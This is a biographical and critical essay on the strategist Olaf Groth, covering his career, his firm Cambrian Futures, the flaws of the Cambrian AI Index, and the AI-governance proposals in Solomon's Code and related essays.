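# Olaf Groth: career, collaborators and main works

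## How did Groth get from international relations to Berkeley Haas?

Olaf J. Groth is a German-American strategist, author and business-school teacher who works on how artificial intelligence affects economies and the rivalry between states. He teaches at the Haas School of Business of the University of California, Berkeley, and runs Cambrian Futures, the advisory and analysis firm he founded. People interested in AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI) tend to come across him through his work on government advisory bodies or through *Solomon's Code*, the 2018 book on AI and society that he wrote with Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley. *Olaf Groth*, a speaker profile from the Abu Dhabi research institute ADIA Lab, lists him as a member of AI councils serving the president of Kazakhstan and the prime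 minister of Malaysia.

Groth took degrees in international relations and spent about fourteen years in telecommunications, aerospace and consulting before moving into business schools. He did not come to the subject through computer science or a university research career. Most of the dates before 2012 come from his own CV, so the early chronology is largely his own account. This is normal for a business career, because companies seldom publish who worked for them and when.

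### Degrees at Monterey and Tufts

Groth came to the United States on what he expected to be a one-year scholarship but stayed, he told the podcaster Gita Wirjawan in 2024. He took a bachelor's degree in international relations and a master's in international policy studies, both with a focus on economics, at what is now the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. He then earned a second master's degree and a PhD at the Fletcher School, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University, near Boston.

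Groth's Fletcher master's was the Master of Arts in Law and Diplomacy (MALD), which does not qualify anyone to practise law. The Fletcher School has since renamed it the Master of Arts in International Affairs, and it now takes two years and sixteen courses. Students must cover some diplomacy, history and politics, some international law, and some economics or business, then specialise in two fields. The fields now offered include international business and technology policy. Groth says his Fletcher degrees focused on business, economics and technology, which would fit those fields, although the options may well have been different in the 1990s.

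Sources differ on the field of Groth's PhD. *Olaf J Groth, PhD*, the biography on the website of his firm, Cambrian Futures, lists it as global affairs. An older Haas biography, preserved in *Olaf Groth*, an entry in Coursalytics' directory of executive courses, lists it as international affairs. Neither gives the dissertation's title, year or subject, and web searches do not turn them up. A catalogue of Tufts theses might list them. Without the year, it is unclear whether Groth finished the doctorate before he went into business or wrote it alongside his first corporate jobs.

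The Fletcher School itself calls Groth a "scholar-entrepreneur-Fletcher alum" in its description of *Olaf Groth and Bhaskar Chakravorti on "The Great Remobilization"* (2024), a recorded conversation between him and one of the school's academics. This is independent support for his having studied there, but it doesn't show which degrees he took.

His biographies also mention additional courses in negotiation at Harvard, economics at Georgetown and finance at Berkeley, but Groth claims no degree from these universities. ADIA Lab specifies Harvard's Program on Negotiation and a Georgetown programme in international trade.

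### Satellite phones, aircraft, chips and consulting

The first job on Groth's CV is as a research associate at Fletcher, starting in 1995. He also worked as a teaching associate in the school's training programme for the Kuwaiti foreign service.

In 1997 he joined the satellite services division of AirTouch Communications, a mobile-phone company in San Francisco. *Attachment 2* (2000), an ownership disclosure to the American telecommunications regulator, the FCC, gives some idea of the division's business. It lists two subsidiaries wholly owned by AirTouch, Globalstar USA and Vodafone Satellite Services. Globalstar is a satellite-phone system whose handsets connect through satellites, so they work at sea or in the desert, where there are no phone masts. An operator needs the right to use radio frequencies in each country it serves, and usually a local company to sell the service there, so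 the job was a reasonable place to start for someone with two degrees in international affairs.

Vodafone, the British mobile group, took over AirTouch, and from 2000 to 2003 Groth was a director in Vodafone's Global Platform & Internet Services group. In these years he worked on new business and developed operations abroad, including ventures in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Caribbean. The FCC document shows that AirTouch owned a satellite business in the year he changed jobs, but it contains no evidence about Groth's part in that business.

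In 2003 Groth next joined Acme Innovation, his most obscure employer, as executive vice president for marketing and business development. The company sold "smart" transport systems. It is probably the unnamed "transportation data start-up" mentioned in an old biography from Aalto University's business school in Finland, which is also in the Coursalytics entry.

He stayed about a year. In 2004 he moved to Berlin to work for Boeing International, which handles the American aircraft and defence manufacturer's business outside the United States. As executive director of strategy and business integration, he led partnerships and the negotiations behind them. From 2005 to 2007 he was director of strategic finance and international market development at Qualcomm, a Californian company that designs mobile phone chips and licenses its wireless patents to other manufacturers. His work there included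 opening new markets and mergers and acquisitions. From 2007 to 2011 he was a senior engagement leader at Monitor Group, a strategy consultancy, where he co-led strategy and innovation projects for companies and governments.

Groth did similar work for a satellite operator, an aircraft maker and a chip designer, though their products had little in common. Each employer wanted to do business in countries where it had little or none, and needed someone to find partners there and agree terms with them. None of the job descriptions mentions AI. The Aalto biography lists "commercial diplomacy" among the subjects on which he advises executives, and the phrase describes these jobs fairly well.

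One of Groth's corporate jobs is hard to date. WSB, a speakers' bureau, lists him as a former vice president for strategy at Q-Cells USA, the American arm of a German solar cell maker, but gives no dates. The Aalto biography seems to list his employers in reverse chronological order: Q-Cells, Monitor, Qualcomm, Boeing, Vodafone, AirTouch. That would put the Q-Cells job at or just after the end of his time at Monitor, around 2011. But this is a guess, because the same list puts the transport start-up last, well out of order.

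The biographies often mix Groth's employers with his clients, as the Q-Cells case also shows. The older Haas biography lists seventeen organizations that he held "managerial roles at or consulted with", including Boeing, Qualcomm, Ferrari, NASA, Siemens and Chevron. Readers can't tell from this list that he worked for Boeing as an executive, or that his dated employment history doesn't include a job at Ferrari.

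Many organisations repeat the same account of Groth's career, but this adds little evidence because they are evidently copying a single text, most likely his own. When KEZAD Group (2022), which runs industrial zones in Abu Dhabi, announced a talk by Groth, its notice credited him with "building strategies, capabilities, programs and ventures across 35+ countries". The same words appear in his biographies at Hult, one of the schools where he teaches, and on his own firm's website. The repetition therefore doesn't help confirm that he worked at Qualcomm, for example. No statement from any of his corporate employers has surfaced, and two of them, AirTouch and Monitor, no longer exist as independent companies. There is no particular reason to doubt that he held these jobs, but the titles and dates come from his own account.

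### Hult and the first Berkeley post

In 2011 Groth set up his own advisory firm, the forerunner of Cambrian Futures, and the following year he began teaching at the private Hult International Business School. He was a professor of practice, a title business schools give to teachers whose standing comes from work outside the university. He taught global strategy and innovation in San Francisco, New York, London, Dubai, Shanghai and Singapore. Until August 2023 he also held leadership roles, including responsibility for the school's teaching in strategy, innovation and economics. According to his CV, Hult voted him professor of the year four times.

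From this point, the universities begin to confirm details of Groth's career. In a November 2023 article about his new book, *The Great Remobilization*, Hult calls him Adjunct Professor of Practice for Global Economy, Foresight, Strategy & Innovation. "Adjunct" means a part-time teacher from outside the regular staff, which matches the CV, where he gave up the full post that year.

Hult was Groth's main academic job for longer than his current biographies suggest, which tend to put Berkeley first. A biography from Hult Ashridge, the school's executive-education arm, written shortly before *Solomon's Code* came out in paperback, lists him as "full time" at Hult and as adjunct faculty at Berkeley.

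Groth's first connection with Berkeley was as a visiting scholar, a research role that need not involve teaching, at the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy (BRIE), which studies how technology and trade shape the world economy. At BRIE he took part in a programme on work in an age of intelligent tools. The author note in Quartz's *Mark Nitzberg, Olaf Groth, and Mark Esposito* lists Hult and BRIE but no post at Haas, while a speaker profile from the SXSW festival lists all three. This is consistent with the order on his CV, where the Haas appointment begins in 2019.

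### What "professional faculty" means

Groth belongs to the professional faculty at Haas, teachers whom the school appoints for practical expertise, outside the tenure track. A tenure-track professor at an American university normally starts as an assistant professor and publishes research for some years before facing a review. Those who pass get tenure, a permanent post from which the university can dismiss them only on narrow grounds.

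Haas's tenure-track and professional faculty are introduced differently. Poets&Quants' *9 New Profs To Greet MBA Students This Fall At UC-Berkeley* (2022) carries the school's announcement of nine new tenure-track assistant professors, which introduces them by their research, including work on illicit supply chains, financial crises and the demand for firearms. European Forum Alpbach's conference biography, *Ph.D. Gregory LA BLANC*, describes La Blanc, a chair of the Haas professional faculty, as a lecturer who has won several teaching awards and worked as a consultant.

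AcademicJobs' *Lecturer Management of Organizations Haas School of Business*, a Haas advertisement for lecturers in another subject, lists the duties as teaching, holding office hours, assigning grades, advising students and preparing course materials. The school keeps a pool of applicants for a year and draws on it only if a need arises. A union bargains for the University of California's lecturers. It is not clear from Groth's biographies whether he formally holds the rank of lecturer, but he belongs to this side of the faculty. That is no criticism of his teaching, but it means the Berkeley name on a book jacket is not evidence that Berkeley has judged his research in a tenure review.

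Groth's biographies differ on his title at Haas. His firm's website calls him "Professor of Practice for Global Foresight, Strategy, Innovation and Policy", as does Adam Mendler's *Interview with UC Berkeley's Olaf Groth* (2023). About two weeks after that interview, Hult listed him as "Professional Faculty" in Haas's Business & Public Policy group. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Olaf Groth*, also uses "Professional Faculty", and ADIA Lab uses both titles on one page.

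KEZAD Group's October 2022 notice suggests how the confusion may have started. It lists Groth as professional faculty at Haas and professor of practice at Hult. A year later he was an adjunct at Hult, and "Professor of Practice" had begun to appear next to Berkeley. This could be a mistake in a shared text, or a looser name for the same job that foreign audiences find easier to understand. None of these sources comes from Haas, so some doubt remains, but "professional faculty" is the better-supported title.

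The sources give the subjects he teaches there but not the course titles. Hult lists strategy, futures and innovation. The Org's *Olaf J Groth*, from a website that compiles staff profiles, lists strategy, international business and AI, without giving a source. He is also faculty director of a programme at Berkeley Executive Education, which runs short courses for working managers. The programme was called Future of Technology in 2023, and his current biography calls it Emerging Technology Strategies.

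In 2023 Groth became a senior adviser and executive-in-residence at Berkeley's Institute for Business Innovation, an advisory role for an experienced business person. Mendler's introduction from that October includes the role. Groth has also been an honorary adjunct professor at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM) since May 2024, according to his biographies and the World Economic Forum. UTM hosted him that month for a discussion linked to the launch of its faculty of artificial intelligence, the country's first. *What's Next for FAI and MAIC* (2024), the university's account of the event, reports his argument that businesses have to earn trust through ethics before the public will accept AI. It calls him "Professor Olaf" throughout but mentions no appointment. ADIA Lab describes this post, too, as a Professor of Practice position.

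## What is Cambrian Futures, and who built it with him?

Cambrian Futures is a small firm in the San Francisco Bay Area that sells research, advice and training on AI and other new technologies. Its best-documented work is a series of studies it wrote for a German political foundation, starting in 2018. The studies cover national AI strategies, which are governments' published plans for AI research, business, skills and rules.

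### Several names for one business

Groth set up the firm in 2011 as Emergent Frontiers Group, according to his CV, and it became Cambrian through his collaboration with Mark Nitzberg. The new name probably comes from a 2015 article in which Groth and two co-authors wrote about "cambrian corporations". The Cambrian explosion was a burst of evolution more than 500 million years ago in which most of the main animal groups appeared.

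The name was in use by November 2018. The imprint of *Vergleich nationaler Strategien zur Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), the first German study by Groth, Nitzberg and colleagues, lists their company as Cambrian LLC, of Berkeley, with the web address cambrian.ai. The author notes in the English edition call Groth the founder of "Cambrian.ai", so the company seems to have also used its web address as a trading name.

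"Cambrian Futures" had replaced both by October 2022. The notice for Groth's talk in Abu Dhabi, KEZAD Group's *Innovation Cafe* (2022), lists him as head of the advisory think tank Cambrian Futures and of a "concept development firm" called Cambrian Designs. His current biographies replace Cambrian Designs with Cambrian Labs, which the World Economic Forum describes as a concept design studio. Cambrian Labs is probably Cambrian Designs under a new name, since the descriptions are so similar.

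The Org lists Groth as founder and chief executive of Cambrian Futures since November 2011. This is right if it means the business he has run continuously since then, which had another name at the time. The firm's staff list, *Our team*, names both Groth and Nitzberg as co-founders, while Groth's own biography calls him the "founding CEO". Groth founded the firm alone if it began in 2011, with Nitzberg joining later, but they founded it together if it began when it became Cambrian. Both descriptions are fair, but a profile that gives the 2011 date and two founders would be mixing them up.

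### What it sells, and to whom

Cambrian Futures' home page, *Clarity & strategy for the edge of the emerging tech economy*, lists three services. The first is research and foresight, which means working out several plausible futures and what a client should do about each. The second is designing concepts for new products or for ways of governing technology. The third is training through workshops, coaching and courses for executives.

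Companies can also fill in a questionnaire called Company AI Readiness (CAIR) to see how prepared they are for AI. It covers seven areas: economic performance, leadership, ethics, data, skills, research and operations. The firm calls it the most holistic assessment of its kind but offers no comparison with others to support this.

The firm says it serves small businesses, large corporations and governments, but its home page doesn't name any of them. One version of the page had four entries headed "Government Research Project", each still showing the website template's instruction to add a short description. Consultancies often keep their clients' names confidential, so the omission isn't suspicious, but outsiders can judge the firm only by what it publishes. Its publications include the studies for the German foundation, white papers, articles, and a newsletter called GeoTech Radar. "Geotech"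 is Groth's word for the interplay of technology, geopolitics and the world economy.

Cambrian Futures lists about twenty people, in places including Hamburg, Copenhagen, Singapore and Ho Chi Minh City. Many have other jobs. The head of business insights also runs an analytics team at Google, the representative in Singapore is an associate professor there, and the manager of engagements works on technology for a bank. So the firm looks more like a network Groth can call on for a project than a consultancy with twenty full-time staff.

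Several members share a former school or employer with him. His chief of staff worked at Monitor Group, two of the senior advisers studied at the Fletcher School, and at least three members have degrees from Hult.

### Nitzberg, Zehr and Straube

Three people besides Groth have been with the firm since at least 2018. All three worked on the first study for the German foundation.

Mark Nitzberg is the only one of the four with a background in AI research. He studied AI at MIT, earned a doctorate at Harvard, led projects in computer vision (getting computers to interpret images) at Microsoft and Amazon, and founded technology companies. He is the founding executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works to make AI systems reliably benefit people. He was Cambrian's principal and chief scientist in 2018 and is now its vice chairman and vice president for AI.

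Dan Zehr is a business journalist who used to write for the *Austin American-Statesman*. He was the firm's editor-in-chief in 2018 and still is, and he is now also vice president of communications. He helps research, write and edit the firm's books and reports, and he teaches journalism at the University of Texas at Austin. According to his biography, he has ghostwritten, co-written or edited twelve books, so he probably shaped much of the prose published under the firm's name.

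Tobias Straube managed the 2018 study and was one of its two senior analysts. He and the other analyst, Toni Kaatz-Dubberke, also worked at the time as consultants for GIZ, the German government's development agency. Straube, who has an MBA from Hult, now lives in Hamburg and is the firm's vice president for research and operations and one of Groth's regular co-authors. According to his biography, he has also worked on AI governance frameworks and a case study of autonomous driving, and co-written eight patents on managing data privacy. The titles here come from the firm's staff list from May 2026. The list isn't perfectly up to date, since Straube's entry gives him two different titles, but it is the best evidence available.

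### The studies for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung is a political foundation close to the CDU, Germany's main centre-right party. In 2018 the CDU-led government was writing its first AI strategy, and the foundation wanted to show German politicians what other countries were doing. The result was a two-part comparison of twelve countries, followed by a third part on Germany.

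Part 1 of Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Comparison of National Strategies to Promote Artificial Intelligence* covers the United States, China, Britain, France, Finland and South Korea. The foundation's page for Part 2 describes it as a continuation with the same purpose. Part 2 probably covers Canada, India, Japan, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, because Part 1's bibliography includes a World Bank data query for those six countries along with the six in Part 1.

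Part 1 of Groth, Nitzberg and colleagues' *Comparison of National Strategies to Promote Artificial Intelligence* (English edition, 2019) begins by criticizing governments for defining AI in very different ways or not at all. China set targets for the size of its AI industry and Britain for its number of future doctoral students, but most of the strategies were too general for anyone to tell later whether they had worked.

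An independent review, also published in November 2018, supports this finding. In *Benchmarking National AI Strategies*, Stefan Heumann and Nicolas Zahn of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found numerical targets for results in only two countries, again China and Britain. China wanted its AI industry to contribute about €1.3 trillion to the economy by 2030, and Britain wanted 2,000 government-funded doctoral students in AI by 2025.

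Part 1 contrasts "AI superpowers" with "fortress countries". The superpowers are the United States and China, where private companies with worldwide businesses drive development. The fortresses are the countries of continental Europe, which had good science and strong protection for individuals but no technology companies of that size. Groth and colleagues put this down partly to public scepticism about digital technology, which made governments protective. The metaphor is inconsistent, because by the end of the passage the fortresses are science and business within each country, which exchange too little. The 2015 article on "cambrian corporations" had already used "fortress firms" as the opposite type.

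Part 1 also identified computing power as Europe's strategic weakness. Most governments had plans for data and for training specialists, but only China and South Korea paid much attention to building computing capacity at home. The trade conflicts of 2018 had shown that a country could lose access to foreign chips. This was a good point to make four years before ChatGPT, when AI policy was mostly about data, talent and ethics.

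Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's summary of the whole series, *Germany needs to get a move on!*, places Germany in the middle of the international field. Germany had strong research and highly automated factories but was behind in computing power, turning AI into products, pooling data and keeping its experts. The recommendations included investment in computing, easier access to venture capital, and a digital ministry or national digital council. *Evaluation of the German AI Strategy*, the foundation's page for Part 3, describes that part as an analysis of the German plan with proposals for improving it. Germany created a federal digital ministry in 2025, but many people had called for one, and nothing links the decision to this series.

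Europe's position has changed unevenly since these findings were published. In 2018 Groth and colleagues wrote that calls for ethical AI had produced hardly any concrete proposals. The European Union has since passed a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. In *Analyse aktueller globaler Entwicklungen im Bereich KI mit einem Fokus auf Europa*, another study for the foundation, Groth and Straube described Europe as a norm-setting force in AI, above all in protecting personal data and human rights, but still thought that its countries should coordinate their strategies better.

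The German government now has the kind of plans for computing power that the series recommended. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, these include a European AI "gigafactory" (a very large computing centre) in Germany and more capacity in national data centres and the cloud.

The complaint about targets has held up best. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, has since reviewed the German strategy in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that the strategy still has no detailed roadmap and, with few exceptions, no specific targets or indicators.

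### How the Cambrian AI Index works

Part 1 also contains a score for each country, the Cambrian AI Index. Nobody can measure a country's strength in AI directly, so the index uses proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. There are 26 of them. The authors sorted them into components, and the components into three segments:

| Segment | Components, with the number of proxies in each |
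|---|---|
| General requirements | Framework conditions (1), data (2), computing power (5), human resources (2) |
| Research and development | General research conditions (2), AI research (5) |
| Commercialisation | Knowledge transfer (2), patents (1), AI startups (4), robotics (2) |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the country's figure for each proxy by the American figure, so that the United States always scores 1.
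2. Take the average of the proxies in each component.
3. Take the average of the components in each segment.
4. Take the average of the three segments. This is the country's score.

For example, South Korea had around 40 AI startups in 2017 and the United States about 1,400, so South Korea's score on that proxy is 40 divided by 1,400, or about 0.03. The startup component is the average of this score and three others: the country's share of the hundred most influential AI startups, its share of investment deals, and its number of active investors.

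Groth and colleagues say they applied no weights because the research needed to choose good ones didn't exist, but averaging in stages still gives the proxies different weights. The startup count is one of four proxies in one of four components in one of three segments, so it makes up 1/48 of the index. Patents are the only proxy in their component, so they make up 1/12, four times as much. No other proxy counts for more than patents, and outsiders can't check the patent figures because they came from a company, M-Cam, whose data are not public.

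### Problems with the arithmetic

The index counts some people three times. The authors had no figures for how many students graduate in AI, so they estimated the numbers by multiplying the count of university scholars who actively publish on it by 7 for master's graduates and by 4 for doctoral students. Nitzberg had derived both multipliers from a sample of leading American laboratories.

Suppose a country has 50 such scholars and the United States has 500. The country scores 50/500 for scholars, 350/3,500 for master's graduates and 200/2,000 for doctoral students, all of which equal 0.1. The multipliers cancel out whatever their values, so the index counts researchers three times, once as researchers, once as master's graduates and once as doctoral students. Going by the table of components, that single count makes up about 11 percent of the whole score.

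The authors warned that they had ignored differences between countries in the number of students per scholar. Separate figures for students would have shown those differences. The country chapters don't quite follow the rule either. Finland's roughly eight active scholars should have given 32 doctoral students, but the chapter has an estimated 20.

It is also unclear how a country is scored when it beats the United States. The authors describe a scale from 0 to 1, but China had more than 700 million internet users to America's 246 million, a ratio of about 2.8. If they capped scores at 1, China got no credit for its extra users, although they chose absolute numbers because more users means more data. A cap would also prevent any country from overtaking the United States. Without a cap, one very high score can hide weaknesses elsewhere. South Korea, for example, had the world's highest density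 of industrial robots, so its robot score could make up for its lack of AI startups.

Another weakness is that the index mixes absolute and relative figures. It counts startups per country, but researchers per million inhabitants and robots per 10,000 factory workers. Finland had 45 AI startups, slightly more than South Korea, so both score about 0.03, even though Finland has about a tenth of the population. There are arguments for either approach, but combining them makes it hard to tell whether a high score means that a country is large or good at AI.

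One proxy was a bet on a particular technology: revenue from FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after they leave the factory. Groth and colleagues included it because Intel and Microsoft expected these chips to become the dominant hardware for AI, though they called this prediction speculation. They cited a paper by Intel engineers in support, but Intel sold FPGAs and so had a commercial interest in the prediction. The AI industry went on to rely mainly on graphics processors, most of them from Nvidia, along with specialised chips such as Google's. The mistake had little effect on the index because this proxy makes up only 1/60 of it.

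They also acknowledged that they chose proxies for which comparable data existed, not necessarily the best ones. They noted that patents are weak evidence of an invention's quality, that most Chinese patents have no force outside China, and that lists of supercomputers may miss military machines.

Heumann and Zahn also criticised AI indices in general. They examined eleven indices and trend reports, mostly by consultants, and found that the majority had serious weaknesses in their methods. Most used a very broad definition of AI, explained their methods poorly, and helped their makers win a position in a new market. The Cambrian index isn't among the eleven, probably because the two publications came out in the same month.

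Some of the criticism still applies. Cambrian is an advisory firm, and its definition of AI, as the ability of machines to learn, think, plan and perceive, is as broad as those Heumann and Zahn objected to. In an earlier German paper, *Erfolgsmessung von KI-Strategien* (2018), Heumann and Zahn had proposed starting from a careful definition and deriving the indicators from it, whereas Groth and his co-authors started from the available data. The charge of secrecy applies less well. Part 1 lists every proxy over nine pages, with its source and the reason for choosing it, and nobody could have found the flaws described above without that list.

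Heumann and Zahn's criticism of data from the investment firm Asgard and the consultancy Roland Berger applies directly to the Cambrian index, which takes its startup counts from them. Asgard didn't explain how it had collected the data or what it meant by a startup. Its list gave equal weight to DeepMind, which Google had bought for around €580 million, and to Bunch, a Berlin company with fewer than ten employees. It was also unclear how the compilers had dealt with the language barrier in China. The Cambrian index partly makes up for this by separately counting the hundred most influential startups, 77 of which were American, but South Korea's 0.03 is still based on the Asgard list.

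## What do his books and essays argue?

Groth has written nearly all of his main works with co-authors. Most of them start from the idea that technology changes faster than the organisations responsible for dealing with it, and that people should therefore redesign those organisations before a crisis forces them to. He applied this idea to companies in 2015, to governments and international bodies in *Solomon's Code* (2018), and to much of the world economy in *The Great Remobilization* (2023). His articles from 2025 are mostly about companies again.

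### Fortress firms

In 2015 Groth published "The future of the global corporation: From fortress firms to cambrian corporations" in the *Thunderbird International Business Review* with Mark Esposito and Terence Tse, two business professors who later wrote *The Great Remobilization* with him. Roughly, a fortress firm closes off its people and knowledge from the outside, while a Cambrian corporation is open to its surroundings and changes quickly, as animals did in the Cambrian explosion.

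The article is only six pages long, so it offers a way of thinking about companies more than a study of them. An obvious objection is that walls can be useful. Apple is secretive and controls its products tightly, and it was the most valuable company in the world in 2015. In the journal's next issue, the three argued that Europe needed an "innovation-driven entrepreneurship ecosystem".

### Solomon's Code: values, trust and power

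Pegasus Books published *Solomon's Code: Humanity in a World of Thinking Machines* in November 2018. Most listings name Groth and Nitzberg as the authors, but the Texas A&M University library adds Dan Zehr. The 2021 paperback is an updated edition with a new title. One retailer lists it as *The AI Generation*, by Groth, Nitzberg and Stavridis. James Stavridis, a retired American admiral and former dean of the Fletcher School, probably contributed a foreword.

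Groth explained the book's title on Tufts Now's podcast *Tell Me More* (2019). He said King Solomon grew rich through wise decisions, then made bad ones that cost his family the kingdom. Groth wanted people to think about the problems of AI before they made mistakes like Solomon's. He and his co-authors interviewed about 100 entrepreneurs, officials, academics and other experts for the book.

The argument starts from a limit of machine learning. An AI system has records of what people have done, such as what they bought and where they drove, but no data on beliefs they have never acted on or the kind of person they would like to become. *Rules for Robots*, an essay by Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's journal, gives the example of an animal lover whose self-driving car swerves to avoid an animal, at some risk to the passenger. The same person might want the car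 to behave differently after having children, but the old data would not show this.

They also worry that such systems will only introduce people to others like themselves, and so remove the friction that makes people change. This depends partly on design, since engineers can make a recommendation system try suggestions that don't fit a person's record, and many do.

People willingly let machines make decisions for them because each decision is small and the service is convenient. In BreakerMag's *Controlling Our Data Before It Controls Us* (2018), Groth said that people should be able to press a button to find out why a machine had made a decision for them, and should be able to opt out.

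The companies that run the systems gain power from the data. Groth and colleagues describe a Californian start-up that helped makers of mobile games set prices for each player based on their behaviour and how much they seemed willing to pay. They also discuss software that assesses job applicants from video interviews. They think it could reduce interviewers' biases and help minority candidates, but might also lead a company that relies on it too much to keep hiring the same kind of person.

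### China, America and Europe

Groth and his co-authors compare how states use the same technology. In China they looked at "social credit" systems, which rate how trustworthy people are. In the United States they looked at software that police in New York and Los Angeles used to predict where crime would happen, and software that courts in Wisconsin and Florida used to estimate the risk a defendant posed. Groth told Tufts Now that he didn't put the two countries "in the same bucket", but that powerful organisations with a lot of data need watching everywhere.

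Publishers Weekly's review of *Solomon's Code* (2018) called the comparison astute, but some of the details have not held up. Groth said that Chinese authorities had stopped people with low scores from buying millions of train and plane tickets. This mixes up two systems. Sesame Credit, the score he and his co-authors described, was voluntary and came from a private company, while the travel bans came mainly from court blacklists of people who had ignored judgments against them. *Rules for Robots* also predicted that participation would become compulsory by 2020. Groth was less sure of this by 2019, and China never introduced a single national score for its citizens.

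Groth and colleagues' account of the American courts has a similar problem. They say that judges couldn't explain the risk scores because the software used neural networks, which are hard to interpret. But the best-known program in those courts, COMPAS, was opaque mainly because its maker kept the formula secret. The difference matters because a legislature can solve a secrecy problem by requiring disclosure, but disclosure does much less to explain a neural network.

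Groth presents Europe mainly as a regulator. He told BreakerMag that a market of 500 million people could make the big internet companies respect its privacy rules. In the Tufts conversation, he said he would also worry about the power of European platforms "if there were any".

He also argued there that AI and data could be more dangerous than nuclear or conventional arms, because harmless applications can double as surveillance tools or weapons, algorithms are harder for outsiders to trace than a shipment of centrifuges, and a developer can send code to a billion households at the push of a button. His argument applies less to the most advanced AI, because companies train the largest models in huge data centres full of specialised chips, and both are fairly easy to find. It applies in full once a finished model is public, because anyone can then copy it.

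Publishers Weekly found the authors too optimistic about jobs. Groth in effect answered that AI would be good for work in the end, but that he worried about the years before then, because neither governments nor companies were doing enough to define new jobs. He expected people to work alongside machines and cited the American chess grandmaster Patrick Wolff, who had compared a strong player paired with a computer to "watching gods play". That example is now out of date, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

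The review still praised the book for its calm tone and lack of doomsday theories. The endorsements on Simon & Schuster's distributor page for the book offer similar praise, though publishers choose endorsements to sell books.

### A Magna Carta for AI

The book ends by proposing a "Magna Carta for the Global AI Economy", a charter of rights and responsibilities that people from many countries and professions would write together. Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito had published the idea by August 2017, before the book came out, in *A Magna Carta for Inclusivity and Fairness in the Global AI Economy*, an essay adapted from the book's manuscript. A month later they published a nearly identical text, *To live in harmony with AI* (2017), with the World Economic Forum. Neither essay gives much detail about who would write the charter or how.

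*Rules for Robots* gives the fullest account of the new international institution that Groth and colleagues wanted. Its central team would track and analyse AI developments around the world, and its congress would debate them in public. Governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations would all take part, in person or online to keep joining cheap. The institution could be independent or part of the United Nations. In 2019 Groth called it a "Cambrian Congress", after his firm.

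They argued against using an existing body because the Bretton Woods institutions, such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, didn't give countries like China, India, Russia and Nigeria enough of a voice. They also argued that if nothing better replaced these institutions, countries would form rival clubs, as China had done when it set up its own development bank for Asia. They saw a practical difficulty too, since the new institution would need people who understood AI as well as the companies did, and some companies were paying such people several million dollars a year.

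The congress would start from nine questions, including how to protect free choice and privacy, what to do about people who refuse to use AI, how to keep AI from damaging elections, and how to deal with false or discriminatory data. The ninth is what kind of permanent international institution the world needs. The congress would therefore have to settle its own design, so the proposal was more a process than a finished plan.

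That may be why they say the congress should "set rules" but don't say how it would choose its members, whether companies would vote alongside governments, who would pay, or what would happen to a country that broke them. They rely on good faith and on giving every side a reason to take part.

The comparison with Magna Carta highlights the proposal's lack of enforcement. In 1215 King John of England accepted limits on his power because rebellious barons had an army. The charter also set up a committee of 25 barons who could seize his castles and lands if he broke his word. Even so, he had the pope annul it after about ten weeks, and civil war followed. Groth and his co-authors describe the intelligent machine as the new king, but a machine can't accept a charter. The companies and governments that run the machines hold the real power. Under the proposal, they would help write the rules, and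 nobody would have the barons' power to enforce them.

Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito (2018) went further in *AI & Global Governance*, a version for the United Nations University, by writing that members would have to put innovation, openness and equity above sovereignty and national interests. Few governments would agree to this, least of all the United States and China, whose consent would matter most. Publishers Weekly called the charter "a noble, if perhaps overly idealistic goal".

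The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign policy institute, argues for a different approach. It expects AI governance to need several overlapping institutions with different members. Most would be existing bodies with new powers, and many would be open only to states. A group of countries could then agree on one problem without waiting for everyone else to agree on all of them. Groth and his co-authors had already warned about such clubs, because AI crosses borders easily and a patchwork of rules would leave gaps. Both points are reasonable, but a patchwork is much easier to build.

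The UN has since set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which resembles the public debates of the proposed congress, and a scientific panel on AI, which resembles the central team. Nothing suggests that either came from Groth's proposal. The dialogue is still taking shape. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), for example, is largely about which priorities the dialogue should address.

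Such clubs have since formed, and the warning has held up better than the proposal. According to *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, in Tech Policy Press, China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026, while the United States was acting through executive power, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

### Testing algorithms like drugs

Groth also wanted algorithms to be tested before companies release them. In the BreakerMag interview, he compared AI with aircraft. Government engineers certify planes and their parts before anyone can buy a ticket, and are sworn to secrecy about what they see. He wanted experts to audit code in the same way, under strict nondisclosure agreements, and confirm that it was "clean".

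But in the same interview he said that even brilliant computer scientists could no longer fully understand how these systems reach their conclusions. If so, an auditor could read all the code and still not know how the system would behave.

Drug trials avoid this problem because they can show whether a drug helps even if doctors don't know exactly how it works. Doctors give the drug to one randomly chosen group of patients and compare them with a group that didn't get it. Groth, Nitzberg and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in WIRED in 2019 that algorithms should go through trials like those the FDA, the American drug regulator, requires. For a social network, this could mean showing a new algorithm to a small random sample of users, checking whether they became angrier or more anxious than the rest, and releasing it to everyone only if they did not.

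The main difficulty is that users affect one another. If an algorithm makes one group angrier, its members will post angrier messages, and the comparison group will read them. Both groups get angrier, so the trial shows no difference. Vaccine trials have a similar problem because vaccinated people also protect their neighbours, so researchers sometimes compare whole towns. A regulator could do the same with algorithms, but such trials are larger and slower.

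Two other differences from medicine are harder to overcome. A drug stays the same after approval, while companies change their software all the time, so the regulator would have to decide which changes need a new trial. And a drug treats a particular illness, while a chatbot has thousands of uses and no single result to measure.

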